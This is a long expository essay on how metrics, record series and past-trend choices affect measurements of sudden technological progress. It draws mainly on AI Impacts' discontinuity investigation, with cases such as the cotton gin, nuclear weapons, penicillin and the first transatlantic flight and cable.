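# Choosing metrics and records to measure sudden technological progress

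## Measuring sudden progress in a technology

Most technologies improve gradually. Shipbuilders launch slightly larger ships, programmers write slightly stronger chess programs, and over decades the small gains form a trend. Sometimes a single invention seems to break the trend. People often cite Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 and the atomic bomb of 1945 as examples. To check whether such a break happened, a researcher needs a measure of how good the technology is, a record of that measure's past values, and an estimate of what the next value would have been without the invention.

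A technology's capability is what it can do at a given date, whether or not anyone has demonstrated it. Nobody can observe capability directly, so people use a metric to stand in for it. A metric is a quantity with a stated unit and a measuring rule, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. A metric that stands for a capability is called a proxy metric, and most technologies have several possible ones. *Measurement of the evolution of technology* (2018) reviews several rival approaches. Knight (1985), for instance, described computers by both function and structure, since a functional comparison can establish that a new computer is an advance without identifying what changed inside it. A "holistic" approach represents a technological characteristic as a vector with several independent components, such as mass, length and time.

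Researchers also disagree on what counts as a jump. Rice and colleagues (1998), cited in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016), meant innovations that could improve performance five to ten times and cut costs by 30 to 50 percent. The 2016 paper found no statistically reliable evidence of jumps in performance in the earlier literature. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million catalog records of electronic components and counted any gain above roughly 26 percent from one observed year to the next as a substantial advance. The research group AI Impacts instead measures jumps in years. It calls progress far above the past trend a "discontinuity" and calculates its size as the years that progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed.

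### The AI Impacts investigation

Researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, and the University of California, Berkeley, founded AI Impacts, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The group's main collection of cases is *Discontinuous progress investigation*, whose primary authors are Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. The group published it in February 2015 and last revised it substantially in April 2020, when it covered 38 trends in 21 case studies.

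The researchers studied bridges, cotton gins and other technologies to help predict the progress of artificial intelligence. People disagreed about whether AI performance would jump on the way to human level, and the researchers thought the answer mattered for planning because a large jump would arguably come sooner than forecasters predicted and bring larger shifts in power. The history of other technologies could provide a starting estimate of how likely such a jump was, which they could then adjust using evidence specific to AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the investigation to support the claim that large jumps are rare in highly optimized domains.

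AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019, after the team had tried to make several years of uneven practice more consistent. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions, including some from questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and a public offer of payment, which Discover reported as $50 to $500 for a strong example. A suggestion could be an object, such as the Burj Khalifa, or a trend, such as building heights.

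The team then looked for metrics related to each suggestion. If someone claimed that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, for example, the researchers would look for past data on hook strength, but also on the cost of hooks and how many fish a single hook could catch, since greater strength might well affect both. In practice, their choice of metrics depended heavily on what data they could find, and they still had around fifty suggestions to look into when they described the method. They also skipped metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons (their example is the number of live fish in Times Square) and metrics very similar to ones they already knew had jumped.

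The team went through each dataset point by point. For each new value, they decided what the earlier trend was, calculated how many years ahead of it the value lay, and recorded every case of more than ten years. A researcher then judged whether the jump was a clear break, and the team noted anything interesting about the circumstances, such as the type of metric and the apparent cause. Much of this process relied on judgment. Grace (2020) described much of the data as at least somewhat unreliable and expected that more work could change many details, but not the broad outlines. Because the team went looking for jumps, its collection gives at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

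### Eight metrics for one machine

A cotton gin separates cotton fibers from their seeds. AI Impacts lists eight metrics that a new gin might be expected to improve:

- the amount of cotton the gin can process per minute in a perfect laboratory
- the amount that users gin per day
- the amount that users gin per worker per day
- the daily amount per worker, with adjustments for the quality of both the cotton and the worker
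- the cost of producing one dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- the number of workers whom ginning injures
- the prevalence of gins
- the value of cotton

A technology can easily improve on one measure without improving on another. A cotton gin that works twice as fast but needs twice as many attendants raises daily output but leaves output per worker unchanged. A faster gin may also be more dangerous. So the claim that cotton ginning improved suddenly in 1793 has no definite meaning until someone specifies which measure improved.

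AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* uses pounds per person per day as its metric. The researchers were most interested in something like the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, which is closer to what users of gins were trying to improve, but inclusive costs are hard to reconstruct. Pounds per person per day is simpler, and historical sources often give it. It leaves out the gin's purchase price, the workers' skill, any animal or water power that replaced human effort, the risk of injury, and the type and quality of the cotton. Purchase price alone can matter a good deal. Joseph Eve's gin of 1788 produced high-quality fiber with little skilled labor, yet many farms still used foot-powered gins in the mid-1860s, seemingly because Eve's machine was expensive. The metric can mislead even when two gins have the same price. A gin that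 processes 200 pounds a day with two workers scores the same as one that processes 100 pounds with one worker, but a planter needs only half as many of the larger gins.

To make a chosen quantity measurable, the researcher also needs a rule for how to gather the information. AI Impacts gives the example of cotton ginned per day by users, as claimed in a source that the team could find within a day of searching online. Without such a rule, two teams using the same unit could produce different series for the same history of ginning. A team that spends a day on the web may find two values with a leap between them, where a team that spends a year in plantation archives finds a dozen small steps. This risk is real for eighteenth-century gins, for which most of the evidence consists of secondhand or thirdhand claims.

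### Records and the past trend

A record is a value better than every earlier value that meets the same rules. "Better" can mean lower, as with error rates. Records in order of date form a record series, such as the lengths of bridge spans that were each the world's longest when built. AI Impacts enters the best value it is confident of at each date and errs on the low side. For example, if a figure for 1909 lies between 10 and 12, the researchers use 10.

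M'Hamdi and Jeong take the 99th percentile of the products on offer each year (or the 1st percentile, where lower is better) and define a technology's frontier as the best such value so far. One exceptional product among thousands hardly moves this frontier, but in a record series it would set the value that every later product has to beat.

The past trend is the line or curve through earlier data used to predict the next data point. AI Impacts usually assumes that progress is either linear, growing by the same number of units each year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage each year. It calculates the average rate between the first and last points of the period a researcher judges relevant. Calculating a rate requires at least two earlier points, so a new value with fewer than two predecessors cannot count as a discontinuity.

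### The size of a discontinuity

For a linear trend, the size of a discontinuity, D, in years, is

D = (new value − last value) / yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts illustrates this with a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800, a gain of 200 units that would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so D = 100 − 5 = 95 years.

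Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, offer a real example of sudden progress. In 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted was 35 kelvins. A year later a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen superconducted at 93 kelvins. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier rate of progress at 0.41 kelvins a year, so the gain of 58 kelvins equals about 141 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves about 140 years.

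On an exponential trend equal periods bring equal ratios, not equal amounts, and the formula uses the natural logarithm of the ratio:

D = ln(new value / last value) / growth rate − years elapsed

The growth rate before the jump is ln(last value / first value) divided by the years between them, using only the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* applies this to the relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one unit of mass of the explosive. The series starts with gunpowder at 0.5, around the year 800, and its last entry before the atomic bomb is hexanitrobenzene at 1.85, in 1942. The growth rate over those 1,142 years is ln(1.85/0.5)/1,142, or about 0.00115 a year. Fat Man, an atomic bomb from 1945, had a factor of about 4,500. ln(4,500/1.85) is about 7.8, which would take about 6,800 years at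 the old growth rate, and subtracting the three years between 1942 and 1945 barely changes that figure.

In other cases the subtraction matters a great deal. Suppose the metric in the first example had stayed at 600 for a century before it went to 800. The gain would again equal 100 years of progress, but 100 years would have passed, so D would be zero. AI Impacts explicitly accepts that a century of standstill followed by a century's expected progress does not count as a discontinuity. The Washington Monument is close to a real example. In 1884 it raised the all-time height record by about nine meters, or nearly 680 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the previous record had stood for 573 years, so D is 106.

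D therefore measures how early progress arrives, which is not quite the same as how abruptly it arrives. A jump from 600 to 800 would look the same to someone living through it whether it came after five years or a hundred. M'Hamdi and Jeong's threshold would also treat the two cases alike, since a gain of one third exceeds 26 percent. The subtraction makes sense for a forecaster, because someone who had extrapolated the old trend would have expected 800 after a hundred years. One could object that hardly anyone would still believe in that trend after a hundred years without progress. However, the formula calculates the rate only up to the last record, so the years without progress do not lower it.

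Measuring discontinuities in years of past progress allows comparisons between metrics in different units, such as kelvins and meters, but the result also depends on how slow past progress was. In AI Impacts' series for the tallest freestanding structure standing at the time, Rouen Cathedral exceeded its predecessor by about four meters in 1876, a discontinuity of roughly 300 years. The Burj Khalifa exceeded its predecessor by about 277 meters in 2009, a discontinuity of only 30 to 35 years. If a metric has always been at zero, any progress equals infinitely many years at the past rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets these first steps aside because every metric that starts at zero has one.

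AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. The 95-year example is moderate, while Rouen Cathedral's four-meter jump is large. To separate cases like Rouen from more convincing ones, the team called a jump robust only if a researcher judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend, and Rouen's did not qualify. This judgment is subjective, but a purely arithmetical rule would count every point that strays from a line through sparse or noisy data.

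### Metric, records and trend

Every input to D depends on someone's decision. If another researcher reads the past trend in the first example as four units a year instead of two, then the 200 units equal 50 years of progress and the discontinuity falls from 95 years to 45.

Additional records can have an even larger effect. A more patient search might turn up nine forgotten machines between the 600 and the 800, showing that the metric rose by 20 units every six months. At two units a year, each step is worth ten years of progress minus the half year it took, or 9.5 years. The ten steps still add up to 95 years, but none reaches the ten-year threshold, so the results no longer show a discontinuity.

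For the atomic bomb, the choice of past records and trend makes little difference. AI Impacts left out many explosives between 800 and 1942, but checked that none before Fat Man had a higher factor than hexanitrobenzene. With a linear trend, or an exponential one that ignores gunpowder, the discontinuity still exceeds three thousand years. The choice of metric matters more. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, while the bombs of 1946 cost roughly $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent at the margin, and about $111,000 on average including development. These estimates are rough and too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar, or even of clear progress. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people care more about the cost of an explosion than about its power per unit of weight,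 so they search harder for savings and find many small ones.

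## What makes a metric a good stand-in for capability

A researcher asking whether explosives improved suddenly in 1945 has to decide whether energy per unit of weight or energy per dollar better represents what explosives can do. The reasons for that choice must apply equally to other technologies, such as batteries or cotton gins.

The textbook section *Technology Forecasting Methods* calls a method direct when it forecasts a parameter that measures the technology's functional capacity or some other relevant characteristic. Forecasters who extrapolate a series of records are using a direct method, and the reliability of their forecasts of capacity is limited by how closely the parameter tracks that capacity.

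### Closeness to purpose

A good proxy measures something close to the purpose people build the technology for. In 1984 Saviotti and Metcalfe separated a product's technical characteristics from the services it provides, a distinction that M'Hamdi and Jeong use in their work on electronic components. A phone's memory and bandwidth are technical characteristics, while taking photographs and finding a street are services. Each service depends on several technical characteristics, so doubling the memory may help a lot or not at all, depending on the rest of the phone and how its owner uses it.

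Lighting efficiency, the share of energy that a lamp turns into light, meets this standard fairly well because people buy lamps for light. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) puts its long-run improvement at about 3.6 percent a year, although modern lighting still turned only about a tenth of its energy into light. The metric ignores color and the price of the lamp, but a more efficient lamp gives more light for the same energy.

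Ship size is a poor stand-in for capability because shipowners want to carry cargo and passengers at a profit, and a bigger hull helps only if they can fill it. AI Impacts estimates that the steamship Great Eastern of 1858 was around 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in Royal Navy ship sizes. Its owners apparently never filled the cargo holds, and they ran it at a loss for years.

The right metric also depends on what the person using it wants to know. *Functionality Versus “Typical Product” Measures of Technological Progress* compares two measures of the electricity used to make computer chips. Electricity per transistor fell exponentially over 12 years, while electricity per typical desktop microprocessor stayed roughly constant because buyers wanted more powerful chips with many more transistors. An engineer who wants to know how efficiently factories make transistors should use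 the first measure, while someone estimating the energy needed to make a new computer needs the second.

A metric can also become a worse measure of how well a technology serves its purpose, even if its unit stays the same. Koh and Magee found very little progress in engines' watts per dollar over 60 years. They suggest that new requirements for fuel efficiency, noise and emissions raised prices. Engines may have kept improving in ways that this metric doesn't measure.

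### Rival technical approaches

New technologies often do an old job by different means, and a proxy that applies to only the old technology or only the new one can't measure the change between them. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, has no value before chips existed, so it can't show whether the chip itself was a jump. Calculations per second can describe mechanical calculators as well as computers, and Koh and Magee's series for it runs from 1890 to 2004.

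Koh and Magee start from functions, such as storing, transporting or transforming energy, and look for measures that fit every device with that function, which they call functional performance metrics. Each metric divides something people want by something they must give up to get it. For energy storage, they use watt-hours per liter, per kilogram and per dollar. For transport, they multiply the power carried by the distance, which works for ropes and drive belts as well as for power lines. On this measure, electrical transmission was perhaps a hundred times better than mechanical transmission in 1890 and about a hundred million times better in 2005.

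Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, uses the same idea to explain why Gordon Moore's forecast for computer chips held up so well. Moore chose a measure with a built-in trade-off rather than a simple figure of merit such as transistor speed. In terms of function, his forecast also continued a trend that was already about fifty years old, though he presumably did not know this.

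A metric that applies to every approach may still be unfair to some of them. By 2005, lithium-ion and lithium-polymer batteries stored the most energy per kilogram of all the devices Koh and Magee studied, but lead-acid batteries still stored the most per dollar of any battery. Capacitors stored about a hundred times less energy per kilogram than the best batteries, although they were improving faster. In the American Ceramic Society's *Useful metrics for comparing new energy storage technologies*, Miller objects to treating energy per kilogram as the gold standard for new storage devices, and argues that it may be among the least important measures in their newest uses. He also rejects the usual alternative, cost per unit of energy. A researcher who judged capacitors by energy per kilogram would see them as far behind batteries and could miss a real advance in some other quality.

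The range of devices measured also affects what kind of trend appears. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found that exponential curves fit performance over time well in all 28 technologies they studied. They interpret their results to mean that exponential trends over time suit data from many designs, while experience curves, which relate progress to cumulative production, may suit a single design made in one factory.

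### A constant stage of development

Laboratory results usually come before products, sometimes long before. Koh and Magee date the invention of the nickel-cadmium battery to 1899 and its commercial introduction to 1949. A record series can follow inventions or products, but switching from one to the other partway through will create an artificial jump.

Suppose laboratory performance runs L years ahead of products, and both grow exponentially at rate r. The last entry in the series is a product with value P. The next, t years later, is a laboratory result, so its value is P × e^(r(t + L)). The formula for exponential trends then gives

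D = r(t + L)/r − t = L

The series contains a discontinuity of L years, where L is the length of the lag, even though the pace of progress never changed. If the lag were as long as nickel-cadmium's, the discontinuity would be 50 years.

AI Impacts' series for superconducting temperature consistently ranks materials by a physical property that scientists measure in the laboratory, so it is little help in working out when anyone could buy a better superconducting cable. M'Hamdi and Jeong, by contrast, consistently use components that manufacturers offered for sale, ordered by release year.

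Even so, M'Hamdi and Jeong withheld two of their original 206 series because of a related problem. Each came from a catalog field that had a single unit but mixed more than one quantity. The field for the current rating of radio-frequency transistors mixed the current a part could handle, where more is better, with the current that leaked through it, where less is better. The field for the supply current of voltage regulators included standby current.

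### Interest in improving the metric

A metric's record probably stays close to what is possible when many people are trying to improve it. If nobody is trying, the record can lag for decades, and the first serious attempt will look like a leap in technology even though the technology already existed.

Physicists who build particle accelerators have long sought higher energies, so particle energy is a good stand-in for their capability. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in it, or in two related measures of accelerator performance. The altitude reached by any man-made object is a worse choice. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun sent shells to about 42 kilometers, a discontinuity of 227 years, but its builders wanted to hit a distant city, and the shells went that high because they were fired so far. Earlier engineers may have been able to build something similar but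 had no reason to.

How much people care about a metric matters most when predicting a technology that many people are working hard to improve. A jump in a neglected metric is real, but it is weak evidence about what happens under steady competition.

### Available data

A good proxy is of little use without past values. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings give a year-end figure for the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which is about as complete a record as a researcher could hope for. By contrast, Koh and Magee found reliable costs for energy storage only from after 1945, and they describe their estimates of power line construction costs as unreliable.

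Many technologies have no usable record of performance over time. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) report reliable performance measures for more than 30 technological domains, but these domains cover less than 15 percent of US patents. In some large fields, including software and clinical medicine, researchers have rarely if ever measured performance over long periods.

This requirement often conflicts with closeness to purpose, because the easiest data to find tend to describe qualities only indirectly related to what people wanted. For example, anyone can look up the height of a tower, but a researcher estimating its worth to its owners and users, net of its costs, would need rents, construction accounts and much else that may not survive.

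### Metrics built to contain a jump

Anyone with enough freedom to define a metric can make one that jumps. AI Impacts gives the example of the average weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Katja Grace's street from one grocery store, over the period when her household discovered that this store had the cheapest seltzer. The rate would rise sharply, but only because the definition picks out one street, one store and the right few weeks, not because seltzer or delivery improved. The chess ratings don't have this problem, since the association did not design them to highlight one program's arrival.

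A milder version of the problem arises when someone picks an ordinary metric because its history is famous. *Metric selection bias* criticizes economists for citing the slowdown in Moore's law as evidence of technological stagnation. They chose Moore's law because its past was extraordinary, and a metric with an extraordinary past is likely to look worse afterward. The cost of shipping a kilogram from New York to Los Angeles has no such history and would be just as reasonable a measure of progress.

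### AI Impacts' two classifications

AI Impacts sorted its 38 metrics in two ways. One classification concerns what the metric describes:

- technical metrics describe basic physical parameters, such as light intensity or the energy of particles in an accelerator
- product metrics describe usable goods or services, such as the size of the largest ships
- industry metrics describe a whole industry, such as the total production of books
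- societal metrics describe society at large, such as deaths from syphilis

The other classification sorts metrics by how closely they match the technology's purpose. A feature, such as ship size, is a desirable characteristic that is far from the full purpose of most work on the technology. A performance proxy, such as the amount of cotton ginned per person per day, approximates that purpose. A value proxy approximates the technology's overall worth, including costs. AI Impacts' examples of value proxies are the real price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

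Thirty of the 38 trends fell into three combinations of these classes, and the other eight were scattered among the rest.

| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
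| All other combinations | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

These figures include discontinuities that the researchers did not judge robust. All five discontinuities in the last row come from a single trend, and their sizes match the book production series, where several entries are a century apart. With gaps that long, a value can easily be a hundred years ahead of a rough trend.

### Is the difference real?

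Product features had about fourteen times as many discontinuities per trend as product performance proxies, partly because similar things were counted more than once. AI Impacts followed four versions of the height record, each with five to eight discontinuities, and many of the same structures appear in several of them. Two measures of Royal Navy ship size add 17 more. If all six trends are product features, as seems likely, they supply between 37 and 49 of the 73 discontinuities in that category. The other ten product features still average between 2.4 and 3.6 each, so repeated counting explains only some of the gap.

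Doubtful cases also affect the comparison. Cotton ginned per person per day is a product performance proxy, and gins from 1747 and 1788 look like discontinuities of over a thousand years each. AI Impacts suspects these jumps reflect missing information about earlier gins. It evidently left them out of the table, since the table shows no large discontinuities for performance proxies. Including them would double the number of discontinuities in that group from two to four and raise its average to 0.7.

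Averages also favor long series. The height records go back to the pyramids, while the chess ratings cover 34 years and had far less time to accumulate jumps. A few series with many jumps have less effect on the share of trends with at least one discontinuity, though longer series still have an advantage. That share is 13 of 16 for product features and 2 of 6 for performance proxies. If all 22 trends were independent and equally prone to jumps, a share as low as 2 of 6 among the performance proxies would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. For large discontinuities, the shares are 11 of 16 and 0 of 6, a result that would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the trends are not independent, and the researchers picked them by hand partly because they expected jumps, so both percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is.

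### Why features might jump more

If the difference is real, it is likely partly because people can get more of a feature by giving up something else. The Eiffel Tower was a discontinuity of about 10,000 years in the all-time height trends, but it did not have to hold offices. An owner with enough money can order a ship several times the usual size. It is much harder to increase the amount of cotton ginned per worker without a better ginning method.

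This would also explain why technical features had fewer discontinuities than product features. For example, using a larger piece of a material does not raise the temperature at which it superconducts.

M'Hamdi and Jeong's catalogs offer some indirect support. In a typical series, only 1.46 percent of products came within 25 percent of the best level so far on the attribute measured. Manufacturers presumably offer parts that are mediocre on any one attribute because buyers also care about price and other qualities. The best values also moved in steps. Among 29 attributes, 49 of the 63 episodes of substantial advance lasted a single observed year. However, the study has no comparable series for overall performance, and it measures yearly gains but not how far ahead of trend they were.

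Koh and Magee instead use metrics that divide performance by a quantity such as weight or cost. This removes the easiest way to set a record, which is to build something bigger. Across 14 metrics, including their earlier ones for information technology, they report no discontinuities even when one technology displaced another, although they allow that the switch to electrical transmission may have been a modest one. But their cases are selective too. They leave out nuclear fission, and they leave out explosives partly because it is hard to get useful work from them. The atomic bomb made an enormous jump in energy per unit of weight, which is the kind of ratio they favor.

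Steady effort is another possible explanation. When many teams compete to improve a metric, someone usually claims each small gain soon after it becomes possible, so few unclaimed gains accumulate. The OECD, discussing a dispute over work by Bloom and colleagues, notes that constant percentage growth in measures such as transistors per chip and US corn yields has tended to require increasing research effort. A smooth trend in a popular metric may therefore be partly due to the growing number of people working on it. A feature that attracts only occasional interest would not get this steady effort.

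The early skyscrapers don't fit this explanation well. New York's builders clearly cared about height, yet the Singer Building of 1908 and the Metropolitan Life Tower of 1909 were each discontinuities of more than 300 years in building height. Perhaps the competition was too new to have used up the easy gains. The trade-off explanation fits these towers better, because an owner who valued prestige could pay for extra height that rents alone would not justify.

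Differences in speed could also produce the gap, because the ten-year threshold requires a larger gain on a faster trend. In Koh and Magee's slowest energy trends, which improve by about 3 percent a year, ten years of progress is a gain of about a third. In their fastest information trend, which improves by about 37 percent a year, it is a 23-fold gain. If performance proxies tend to improve faster than features, they will have fewer discontinuities even if each technology advances in equally uneven steps. Separating the effect of speed from the effects of effort and trade-offs would require comparing features and performance proxies that improve at similar rates, and six performance proxies are too few for that.

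Of these explanations, trade-offs fit the table best because they account for both the high count among product features and the lower count among technical ones. But the evidence is thin enough that a new sample could overturn the ranking.

### Nuclear weapons

Energy per unit of weight is a better metric for explosives than ship size is for ships. It applies to both chemical and nuclear explosives, and a bomb's weight affects how easily it can be delivered. An air force delivering Fat Man's energy with TNT would have had to carry about 4,500 times the weight, so the discontinuity of about 7,000 years reflects a change that would have mattered to a military planner in 1945.

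A bomb's energy is an imperfect measure of how much it destroys. The radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so the area it destroys grows with the two-thirds power. A single bomb equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT therefore destroys about 1/27 of the area that 20,000 separate one-ton bombs would. Dividing Fat Man's factor by 27 crudely adjusts for this and gives about 167. That is still a discontinuity of around 3,900 years at the old growth rate, so the jump per unit of weight remains large when the metric better reflects destruction.

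Counting the area destroyed would also make nuclear explosives look about 27 times less impressive per dollar. But the price of an explosive leaves out the aircraft and crews that deliver it, and one atomic bomb needs far fewer of both than thousands of ordinary bombs. The cost of destroying a given area, including delivery, would be closer to what a government at war wants to know, and it could show a jump that doesn't appear in the price of explosives alone.

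### Penicillin

AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in US syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, even though penicillin seems like an obvious candidate for a jump in medicine and syphilis was one of the main diseases it treated. Reported US cases fell steeply after 1941, also without a discontinuity of that size.

Both are societal metrics, and a drug's quality is only one of the things that affect them. Deaths also depend on how many people catch the disease, how many of them see a doctor and what else the doctor can prescribe. Untreated syphilis can kill many years after infection, so a new treatment's effect on deaths is spread over time. Even if deaths responded immediately, a perfect cure that reached an additional tenth of patients each year would reduce them by a tenth of their original level each year for a decade, although each treated patient's prospects would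 change completely. Deaths can therefore decline smoothly even when treatment improves suddenly.

Whether a metric should include the spread of a technology depends on the question. Magee deliberately leaves it out to study what devices can do. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) adapted Joseph Martino's 1969 definition of technology forecasting to reflect the practice of treating the rate of diffusion as critical. Syphilis deaths are a suitable metric for when the disease stopped killing people, but the effectiveness of treatment is a better proxy for the capability of medicine.

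AI Impacts also looked briefly at effectiveness and found no sign of a large discontinuity. Among patients who took the medicine, penicillin does not seem to have worked much better than its arsenic-based predecessor. But it was far less unpleasant, so people were more likely to accept and complete treatment. That advantage should appear in the inclusive cost of treatment, which counts the patient's suffering as well as the bill, but AI Impacts had no ready figures for it. Inclusive costs were also already falling fast, since doctors had treated syphilis with mercury and deliberate malaria infection not long before penicillin.

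## Thresholds and trade-offs that one number hides

A metric can jump even when every property of the technology improves gradually. This happened to the speed of crossing the Atlantic in 1919. AI Impacts tracks the fastest trip that carried, or could have carried, a person across the ocean, and finds that the first non-stop flight came 351 years ahead of the trend. Steamships had held every record since 1841. Airplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but they could not set a record until one could fly all the way across.

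### How a range requirement creates a jump

Suppose that ships can cross an ocean and aircraft cannot yet do so. Let s(t) be the speed of the fastest ship in year t, a(t) the speed of the longest-range aircraft, r(t) the range of that aircraft, and R the width of the ocean. The metric, M(t), is the highest speed among vehicles with a range of at least R:

M(t) = s(t) while r(t) is less than R

M(t) = the larger of s(t) and a(t) once r(t) reaches R

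Let T be the year when aircraft first have enough range. If aircraft are faster than ships by then, the metric jumps by the gap in speed, a(T) − s(T). If they are still slower, the metric keeps following ship speed until aircraft overtake ships, and then climbs faster. In both cases, s, a and r can be smooth.

The size of the jump in years depends on how quickly ships were improving. If their speed grows by g knots a year, then

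D = (a(T) − s(T)) / g

where s(T) is the speed that the ship trend predicts for year T. Using the predicted speed already accounts for the years since the last ship record. If aircraft speed grows by h knots a year, every extra year that aircraft take to reach the required range adds (h − g)/g years to D. Slow progress in range therefore makes the eventual jump in speed larger.

### The first non-stop Atlantic flight

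In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. The ocean liner record, set in 1909, was about 26 knots. If this gain of 80 knots in ten years was 351 years ahead of a linear trend, ships must have been gaining about 0.22 knots a year.

The Wright Flyer of 1903 also had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. If it could have flown the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, it would have reached the liner speed of 1909 six years early, which is too little to count as a discontinuity. But the first airplanes flew only hundreds of feet at a time. As their range grew, so did their speed, by an average of 5 knots a year between the Flyer and Alcock and Brown's bomber. Each year of waiting therefore added (5 − 0.22)/0.22, or about 22 years, to the eventual discontinuity, so the sixteen years of waiting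 account for nearly all of its 351 years.

Aircraft speed itself did not jump in 1919. AI Impacts also examined flight airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, which did not require crossing an ocean, and found only one discontinuity of more than ten years, in 1956.

The size of the jump in crossing speed at the 1919 Atlantic flight came from the width of the ocean and the difference between two growth rates. Across a narrower sea, the same history of aviation would have produced a smaller, earlier jump. AI Impacts treats the flight as support for the idea that discontinuities accompany fundamental changes in technology, since flying is a very different way to cross an ocean. However, the fundamental change came in 1903, at a speed that would barely have stood out.

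### Intercontinental missiles

Until the late 1950s, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was in a piloted aircraft. In 1957, the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, cut the delivery time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates the missile's speed at around 10,000 knots and the discontinuity at around 500 years.

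An airplane can fly far while flying slowly, so the size of the 1919 jump depended on how aviation happened to develop. A ballistic missile has much less freedom. It coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it has to start fast enough to come down on the other side of the ocean. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at speed v at the most efficient angle, 45 degrees, travels a distance of v²/g, where g is now the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is v/√2. To cover a distance R, it therefore needs a horizontal speed of

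√(gR/2)

For 1,600 miles, this is about 3,550 meters per second, or roughly 7,000 knots.

AI Impacts also works backward from the threshold for a large discontinuity, which is 100 years ahead of the trend. To stay below it, the first missile would have needed a horizontal speed of less than 2,314 knots. A missile that slow, fired at the best angle, would have landed less than 300 kilometers away. AI Impacts is unsure how fast the R-7 was, but any missile that crossed the Atlantic at that date was almost certain to produce a large discontinuity. The main way to avoid one would have been for aircraft to become several times faster first.

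### Watching both trends

Before 1919, someone who followed aircraft as well as ships could have predicted a jump in crossing speed. They would have extrapolated aircraft range to find when it would reach 1,600 miles, then extrapolated aircraft speed to the same date. For missiles, physics already fixed the approximate speed, so a forecaster only had to predict when rockets would have enough range.

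D measures the surprise of a forecaster who looks only at the record series and ignores every technology that doesn't yet qualify for it. A discontinuity of several hundred years may not surprise someone with more information. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, US Air Force leaders of the 1940s already saw the potential of intercontinental missiles, though they described them as a supplement to airplanes.

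Hindsight makes this kind of prediction look easier than it was. We know that airplanes and rockets reached the required range, so we know which trends to draw. A forecaster at the time would have had to consider technologies that never reached it, and small errors in the date matter because each year of delay adds 22 years to the discontinuity. Even so, tracking technologies that fall just short of a requirement takes little effort and can give some warning.

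### The length of a telegram

Transatlantic message speed has a similar requirement. Samuel Morse sent a telegram from Washington to Baltimore in 1844, but messages between Europe and North America still went by ship until a cable connected the continents in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the discontinuity from that cable at 2,085 years and the one from an improved cable in 1866 at 1,335 years. The researchers expected jumps to be more likely in such a narrow metric because it excludes systems that work only on land or over short distances.

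The result also depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts says it chose 140 characters "somewhat arbitrarily". A ship carries a long letter as fast as a short one, but a longer telegraph message takes longer to send because the operator sends one signal at a time. If a cable carries w words an hour and a ship takes H hours, the cable is faster only for messages of fewer than w × H words.

The cable of 1858 took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At that rate, 1,400 words would have taken about nine and a half days, roughly as long as a fast ship needed. A message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, would have taken four hours. So the cable was more than fifty times faster than a ship for a 25-word message, but no faster for one of more than about 1,400 words.

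This break-even point is uncertain because the cable's speed varied widely. President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours, and at that speed the break-even point would rise to about 3,400 words. The official first message had only 14 words but took about 17 hours, which would lower it to about 190. The message that AI Impacts chose is shorter than all of these lengths, so the cable beats the ship in each case, but by very different margins.

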